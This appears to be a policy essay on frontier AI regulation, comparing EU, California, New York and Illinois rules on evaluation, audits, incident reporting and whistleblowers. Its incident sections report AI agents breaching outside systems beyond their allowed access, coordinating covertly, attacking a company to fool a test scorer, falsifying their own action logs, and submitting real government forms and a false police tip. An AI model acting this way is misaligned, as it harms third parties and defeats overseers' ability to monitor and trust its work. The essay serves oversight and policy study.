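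Only the European rules set outside standards for much of the safety work. Companies that sign the Code must protect their models at least against thieves who aren't backed by a state and against insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the company. They must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Their evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and documentation and, where appropriate, access to a model's internal activity and to a version with minimal safeguards. Each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must justify that choice to the AI Office. None of the four laws sets a maximum risk that a model will help a novice make a weapon.

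### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators should have the same kinds of resources as an internal team. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, the same minimum that the AEF-1 standard suggests.

There are two exceptions. Under the first, a company needs no outside evaluator for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. This exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely cover a new flagship, because companies build flagships to score higher.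 The company makes the comparison itself, however, and a model that had learned to hide an ability could look safer than it was.

The other exception applies when a company searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting twenty business days, and can't appoint one. It may then proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because there are so few evaluators. Without it, a release might be delayed because METR was busy, which would be hard to defend if the model posed little danger. But a company might also fail to appoint an evaluator because it offered poor terms, and the AI Office would have to distinguish that from a real shortage.

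Companies still control the choice of evaluator under the Code, and evaluators may not always get the recommended twenty days. OpenAI has signed the Code, but SecureBio had four days with Astra. This doesn't prove a breach, since the twenty days are a recommendation and OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer. It does suggest that the AI Office will have to press companies to follow the recommendation if it is to have much effect.

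### What Illinois will audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from developers' own documents about themselves to independent verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

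The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. In return, the company may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied, and an explanation of any material departures;
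- an assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority;
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed;
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is better than most of the voluntary arrangements because the company can't withhold an unfavorable report entirely. It can still redact trade secrets and details that affect security, but it must describe and justify what it removes.

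The audit mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises. If the company had promised more than 60 hours of testing and testers stopped at 60, the auditor would have to report the departure if it was material. The auditor could recommend improvements to the company's policies, but only to ensure compliance with the law, so a company that promised a ten-hour test could still get a clean report.

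The depth of the audits is also uncertain. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has no generally accepted standards yet. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists demonstrated competence, including experience working with frontier safety specialists, among the law's conditions for auditors. But Illinois won't license auditors, and each developer chooses its own. California's criteria for independent verification organizations, due by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, could help fill the gap, but Illinois doesn't require its auditors to meet them.

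California also considered requiring independent audits from 2030 in an earlier version of SB 53, but legislators dropped the provision in response to opponents' concerns. Bills in New York and Illinois both included annual third-party audits when Bommasani and colleagues wrote about them in June 2025, but only Illinois kept the requirement.

### Would binding standards come too early?

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports the objection that binding standards would be premature. If a law had banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, whether Sol could be released would have depended on a disputed scoring rule. Sol's time horizon was well below that limit when METR counted its cheating as failure and far above it when METR counted the cheating as success.

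Waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, while acting early may lock in a bad rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this an evidence dilemma. California's SB 53 partly addresses it by letting companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write better laws. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

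This is a good defense of requiring companies to publish frameworks and keep to them, but a less convincing description of California's law, because SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and employees have some protection if they report violations. But nobody has to examine the company's evidence from the inside, now that the audit requirement is gone. The Carnegie report accepts that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It also presents SB 53 as a first step, so judging the law as a finished system would be unfair.

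Making promises binding may also lead companies to promise less. A lawyer who knows that the attorney general can sue over a missed commitment will prefer "we conduct appropriate testing" to "our testers attack the filters for 100 hours". The company would then break fewer promises, but outsiders would have less to check. New York's demand for detail and the reviewers at Binghamton may help. The only complete solution is a minimum standard that applies however cautiously the company writes, but choosing that standard is again difficult.

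It seems sensible to set standards for how companies test first, and to wait for better measurements before setting limits on test scores. Officials can decide that an outside evaluator needs twenty days, or that a tester needs a version of the model without refusals, even while experts argue about what a time horizon means. The EU Code already includes some standards of this kind. However, a company could follow every procedure and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too dangerous.

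### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, and they may also welcome rules that burden their future competitors. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". A suspicious reader could take their support as evidence that the bill suited them.

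The evidence is mixed, though. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly in September 2025, Anthropic supported it, but the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. The bill's revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations, exempts small companies from the most expensive duties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs at most $600,000, which is about 0.12% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take about 0.2%. Staff time and delays would add to this, but the total is unlikely to decide who can compete in a business where training a model costs far more.

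Detailed licensing, or a rule that only a few approved laboratories could satisfy, would be more likely than the present laws to entrench incumbents.

### Do the state laws conflict?

A developer that operates nationwide has to follow every state's law, and fifty different safety regimes would waste a lot of time that people could spend working on safety. So far the states have mostly avoided this. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template, including definitions and thresholds. Illinois also prohibits its cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models.

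The remaining differences are mostly in strictness. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's and that only Illinois requires audits. A company can handle both differences by following the stricter rule everywhere. The laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, but no example of that is apparent in them.

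The states have also prepared for a federal law. A developer can satisfy the Illinois statute by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law also requires comparable independent audits. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reporting. These clauses reduce duplication without letting a weaker federal law replace a stronger state one, unless Congress expressly overrides the states.

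However, if the template shared by the three states is too weak, all three laws have the same weakness, and a company that meets the template's requirements can truthfully claim to comply with every American frontier safety law.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. The laws identify a frontier model by the computing used to train it, because computing is easy to measure and has tended to increase with ability. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, a developer can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it work for longer. The American definitions count the computing used for original training and later modifications, but not the computing used to run the finished model.

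Legislators have been cautious about letting regulators update the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues had advised states to keep the ability to revise thresholds over time and to replace the metric itself if necessary.

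Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose instead to regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI. The rules might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or on computing passes a certain amount. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether each new model counted as frontier. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for a separate law about each one.

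They also argue that many dangers come from the company's conduct as a whole. A thief could steal research secrets that aren't tied to any one model, and an insider could sabotage the systems that monitor all the company's models. Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model would have missed the July breach of Hugging Face, but rules for the company can cover what happens in the laboratory. Regulating particular uses instead would put much of the burden on hospitals, schools and other customers, who know less about the models than the developers do and might decide not to use them.

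The American state laws are already a compromise between these approaches. A model's training brings its developer under the law, the developer's revenue determines how much the law requires of it, and the framework covers internal use and governance as well as released models. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company such as Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on research and stay below the $500 million revenue threshold because it sells almost nothing. It would not have to produce a framework in any of the three states or undergo an audit in Illinois, although a threshold based on spending would cover it.

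Regulating only large companies would also leave gaps. A small firm might modify someone else's published model, or reproduce last year's dangerous capability for a fraction of the original cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses will still have a role, but they expect the new and least understood risks to appear first at the companies that spend the most, roughly five to ten firms in the United States. They are probably right, which makes those companies the sensible place to start. Regulators then need to learn about a dangerous capability while only a few companies have it, because rules aimed at large developers will be much less useful once small ones can build the same capability.

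## How should serious incidents be reported and investigated?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an evaluation designed to measure how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found one another, divided up the work and attacked another company, which the evaluation was not designed to study. Incident reports can describe failures that nobody thought to test for, as well as behavior that is too rare for scheduled tests to catch.

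A report can also prompt other companies to look for the same failure. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had searched its own test records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems without anyone noticing at the time. The search covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the models gained access because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

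Several independent groups already collect AI incidents in public databases. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call these databases a good first step but find that they often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents, partly because developers participate little. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Eight of the nine also have other reporting systems.

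### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its account of the breach and OpenAI's together give this sequence:

- In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and the next warning.
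- On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to more activity involving a message board. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation.
- Between July 11 and July 13, agents in a new round of tests broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
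- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day it concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, told Hugging Face and began to contain them.
- On July 21, OpenAI told the public.

The victim therefore reported the attack before the developer knew about it. For several days Hugging Face had evidence of the damage, while OpenAI had evidence of the cause as well as the earlier warnings. If both companies had been reporting to one office, it might have connected the two sooner. This is one reason to accept reports from victims, users and employees as well as developers. Wei and Heim point to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and state governments all contribute because no single group sees all the harm.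 California's SB 53 also provides for a hotline that the public can use.

OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, it added that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior, and the two groups published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

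They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The agents organized projects too large for any one of them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent sent out around a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks.

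METR also corrected the account of the motive. The agents could already produce the answers the test required, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Better protection for the answers might have been enough to prevent a repeat if the agents had only tried to get the answers. Because they tried to deceive whoever checked their work, the company also needs records that its agents can't alter.

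### Did any law require OpenAI to report it?

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that it arguably did not require a report. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of four events:

- a death or injury that results from a loss of control of a model;
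- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a death or injury that results from unauthorized access to a model's weights;
- deception by a model that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so the incident could count only as deception. For that, a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate the increased risk.

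When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings make the case for deception much stronger, because falsifying a record so that a checker will misread it is deceptive by any ordinary definition. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, and that a scorer isn't one of the company's safety controls.

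The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to establish. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach quite remote from an event that kills 50 people, and note that most improvements in a model's abilities could also be said to increase risk. But hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented.

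The breach was probably closer to a reportable incident than it seemed in July, but a court could reasonably decide either way. The more basic problem is that a company may need a finished investigation to tell whether an incident meets the definition. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, a report would have been due on August 4, three weeks before METR published the strongest evidence that one was required.

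The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is a better fit because it requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was injured. A lawyer could also dispute whether the code applies, because an internal prototype led the attack and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

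The American state laws wouldn't have produced much information in any case, because they ask for little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, whether similar incidents had occurred before, and how long OpenAI took to notice. OpenAI's voluntary report in August answered several of these questions, and some of the answers were embarrassing for the company. But the report left out the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

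### Deadlines don't help if nobody has noticed

OpenAI made the breach public one day after it identified its agents as the likely cause. That would have met New York's 72-hour limit, the strictest state deadline for incidents that don't threaten anyone's life. The longer delays came earlier, in the week between the attack and its discovery and in the weeks after the first warnings. A shorter deadline wouldn't have reduced those delays, because deadlines normally run from when a company discovers an incident.

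Other incidents in 2026 took much longer to be reported. OpenAI told Australia about a breach involving the government's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to detect the breach and the time it then took to notify Australia. A regulator would need to know how long each step took, since slow detection calls for better monitoring and slow notification may call for a fine.

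Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted incomplete applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. On July 18, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to detect this and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

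None of these events clearly fits the state definition. A false tip about a homicide could easily get somebody hurt, but unless that happens, the company has to report it only if it meets the narrow test for deception. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing to report the visa applications to the government itself. But companies can find such incidents only if they keep good records and search them, and the state laws' reporting duties give them little reason to do so, because a company that monitors its agents less discovers fewer incidents and has fewer to report. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor, which would let a regulator penalize a company for something it should have noticed.

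### What the federal government asked for in October

In response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates AI policy, quickly announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* quotes the group calling this a duty rather than an option and warning that it would not tolerate late reports. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the group didn't say how it would enforce the demand or what penalties companies might face. At its first formal meeting, the group asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a reporting process.

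On October 16, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices cover incidents from preparation to recovery. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any existing reporting duties, share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

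| Rule | What a company should report, and when | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026; fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four incidents, within 72 hours | Yes, from January 1, 2027 |
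| Illinois SB 315 | The same four incidents | Yes, but the law's first duties begin on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 2 days; serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days; a death, 10 days; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, 15 days | Yes, for companies that sign it; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | Incidents involving a company's models, immediately | The White House calls it mandatory but has named no penalty |
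| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | No |

The European rules also require a company to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Kodama and Chen. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. This approach seems better than a single report, long or short, because officials learn early that something has happened and engineers don't have to guess at the cause while they are still containing the damage. With the Hugging Face breach, a first notice on July 21 would have given the wrong motive, and a later report could have corrected it.

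### What should trigger a report?

The state laws mostly define incidents by the harm they cause, while the October practices define them by what the agent did. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. By that definition, OpenAI would probably have had an incident to report in May, when its agents reached the internet without permission.

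A definition based on behavior is easier to apply in the first few hours, when a company may know what its agents did but not how much harm will follow. It also produces evidence before people get hurt, whereas under a harm-based rule officials hear about many incidents only when they are already public. Arnold and Llerena would keep loss of control and deception as triggers but add any event likely to change the government's view of the risks, such as an unexpected ability in biology or the failure of a security measure. Their list is sensible, but "likely to change the government's view" is too vague to enforce by itself, and they accept that an agency would have to write more precise rules.

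Companies take advantage of unclear definitions. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that had to give regulators documents about safety defects. The manufacturers denied that the problems were defects or related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problems. Several states required companies to report stolen personal data but exempted encrypted data, and some companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

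American law also has too many definitions of cybersecurity incidents. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 federal agencies. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a common rule for critical infrastructure, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. When CISA published its draft in 2024, business groups objected that it covered too many companies and too many minor incidents.

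National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that federal law treats the computer system as the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the October practices treat the AI system as the source of a control incident. The Hugging Face breach was both, while the visa applications were a control incident but not a cyberattack. If an outsider tricks an agent into stealing files, the practices don't primarily count that as a control incident, because the agent was following instructions. The distinction helps researchers who want to know why agents misbehave, but it matters much less to the owner of the files. A reporting form could have one broad trigger and a separate question about the type of incident, so that companies wouldn't have to classify an incident before deciding whether to report it.

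### Near misses

Most industries with mature reporting systems also collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

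The June 27 alert at OpenAI was at least a near miss. Staff saw that agents had found a way to communicate, but they let the evaluation continue, and two weeks later other agents used a similar board to organize the attack. A report to an outside body might not have prevented this, since the staff who thought the activity was harmless would also have decided what to write. But having to explain their decision to someone else might have made them look again. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

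Reports of near misses could overwhelm an agency, so it can't treat every one as an emergency. The TechRadar commentary counts more than 80 incidents at four developers between July and October, or roughly 20 a month, and about half reached an outside party. A small office could read 20 reports a month. But if there were 300 near misses for each of the 40 or so incidents that reached outsiders, there would have been 12,000 near misses in the same period. That ratio comes from hospitals and may be quite wrong for AI.

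Officials could ask for less information about minor events, and less often. A company might report a serious incident within days and send a summary of its near misses every three months, grouped by cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting partly to save companies time. It would also make patterns easier to see, which is the main reason to collect near misses. Officials may not learn much from one agent getting around a faulty control, but they would if 50 agents at three companies got around the same kind of control.

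### Who should receive reports, and may they punish the company?

Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes the names. With certain exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the reports to punish anyone. People trust NASA with their mistakes partly because it doesn't regulate airlines. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975, including information that nobody could get elsewhere.

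American railroads copied aviation's voluntary reporting system, and NASA runs both. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the program was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that such a system would work as well in AI as it does in aviation. Airlines share an interest in convincing the public that flying is safe, and labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs. AI developers compete fiercely over technical secrets, and most of their employees have no union.

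Wei and Heim find that few incident reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two purposes call for conflicting designs. Learning requires candor, and people are less candid about mistakes if admitting them can lead to a fine. But a company that has injured somebody shouldn't escape the consequences by reporting it. The usual solution is two systems. Companies must report serious harm to a regulator that can penalize them, while they and their employees can report near misses to a body that can't.

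The federal steps of October 2026 mix the two. Neither NIST nor the NSA regulates AI developers, so they could serve in a role like NASA's. But the Super Intelligence Force also demanded full cooperation with law enforcement and said it would not tolerate a lack of accountability. A company deciding whether to volunteer an embarrassing near miss to NIST will want to know whether prosecutors could read the report. The White House could help by promising that prosecutors won't receive near-miss reports unless there is evidence of a crime.

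### Legal exposure and secrets

Companies have good reason to worry that what they write down about an incident will be used against them. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Hoefer points out that a candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would also help anyone who wanted to sue. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving investigators with less evidence than if nobody had asked for a report.

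This is a strong argument for protecting the report, but not for protecting the company from liability. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using a near-miss report as evidence while still letting them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. It could also increase the penalties for a company that knew of an incident and didn't report it. Otherwise a company may be safer not reporting, especially when few outsiders could find out about the incident.

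A report may also leak sensitive information, such as a weakness that other attackers could use or details of how a company trains its models. It makes sense to give different people different versions. Officials need the details, and companies that use the same vulnerable software need a warning. The public can usually wait until somebody has repaired the weakness, though the wait need not be long. Hugging Face published a detailed technical account, including code, on July 29, less than two weeks after it announced the breach. OpenAI's report came four weeks later and contained no code.

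Some states have gone too far in protecting secrets, with laws that limit what agencies can do with companies' assessments of the risks of using models internally. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security. A state emergency office that learns a model has a dangerous new ability should be able to tell the federal officials who would have to respond.

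### Who should investigate?

An incident report usually contains the company's own explanation, which can be wrong even when it is honest. OpenAI needed outside help to understand why its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found the motive because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned remedies.

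Those were arguably the most useful subjects for preventing a repeat. OpenAI's own report found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting parts of their environment. It also described new protections, which CyberScoop reports will alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and automatically pause the work if the problem isn't resolved. OpenAI said its models were sometimes over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT. These claims are encouraging, but the METR and Redwood investigation couldn't check them. The 30-minute alert also depends on monitoring that detects the problem, and staff can still misjudge what it shows, as they did on June 27, when the monitoring worked.

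METR has since argued for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which training runs had encouraged the behavior, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks for METR's investigation of its July incidents and says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can now test the explanation from Anthropic's own inquiry, which found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

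The usual model for a more independent investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every American airline crash. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, but the board decides what to examine, determines the probable cause and publishes its conclusions. It can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, but it makes recommendations to companies and regulators, and the Department of Transportation has to respond in writing to those it receives. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. Wei and Heim think this separation from regulation makes companies more willing to take part.

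An AI board would need some different methods from crash investigators. Aircraft wreckage stays more or less as it fell, but a developer may retrain or delete a model within weeks, and agents may have altered their own logs. The October practices therefore call for companies to preserve model weights and test environments after an incident, and to keep records that are hard to tamper with. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that led the attack, so investigators should be able to run it again if OpenAI lets them. An AI board would also need to report faster. Major crash investigations often take a year or more, and by then a developer may have released several new models with the same fault. The board could publish the basic facts within a month and its view of the cause later.

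An AI board would also have to choose its cases. The NTSB can investigate every airline crash because there are very few, whereas the AI board might begin with incidents that harmed outsiders or involved deception of the developer. For the rest, it could review the companies' own investigations and reopen the doubtful ones.

### Can the agencies use what they receive?

Perhaps the best objection to collecting more incident reports is that they do little good if nobody reads them. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, the state still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about AI incidents. Federal agencies are not much further along. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST still plans to study what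 AI incident reports should contain. It also reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

An agency without enough specialists could still do useful work at first. It could check that a company had told the victims, compare new reports with old ones from other developers, and pass serious cases to paid outside investigators. If reports arrived in a standard form, much of the comparison would be routine. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a large number of incidents makes them look ineffective, which is another reason to let a separate body collect the reports.

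Even a well-staffed agency would mostly learn what companies had found and decided to report. Freedman and Hadfield, in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), argue that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents, since the three organizations' systems had been breached for months without anyone identifying Claude as the cause. It is slightly unfair for the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had announced before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

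## How can outsiders get evidence a company does not volunteer?

Outsiders can get some evidence without relying on an audit or the company's own incident reports. An employee may reveal it, a regulator may order the company to hand it over, a government laboratory may find it using expertise that private evaluators lack, or someone with an ordinary account may test the public product without warning the company.

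These sources provide different evidence. For example, if a developer promises that testers will attack its filters for 100 hours but they stop after 60, an engineer on the testing team will know, but an investigator with a chatbot account won't find out.

### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide that the Directive covers almost anyone who has a working relationship with the company.

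| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers |
| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
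| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The company, a public authority, or in some urgent cases the public |
| In force for frontier AI | January 2026 | August 2, 2026 |

The Californian definition would probably cover a biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge, but it might not cover a server engineer who notices that somebody has switched off a customer's filters. The engineer could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers every employee but mainly protects reports of broken laws. The frontier laws set so few standards that a company can do something quite dangerous without breaking them. SB 53 protects a report of serious danger even when the company has broken no law, so it is broader on this point than the European rules.

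California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees, although earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. It therefore leaves out embedded evaluators and many of the people developers hire to attack their models.

Former staff can sue under SB 53 if they lost their jobs over a protected report. The law is less clear about people who first speak up after leaving, and they usually worry about confidentiality agreements. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the practice only after journalists obtained the documents.

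The EU's AI Office runs a tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is slow enough that a developer might release another major model in the meantime. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but if she were fired for reporting, it is doubtful that a European law could get her job back.

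SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. Such a channel could have taken the June alert about OpenAI's agents to people with more authority than the on-call staff. But employees can report only what they know, so no channel would have helped in the days before OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

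### The dismissals at OpenAI

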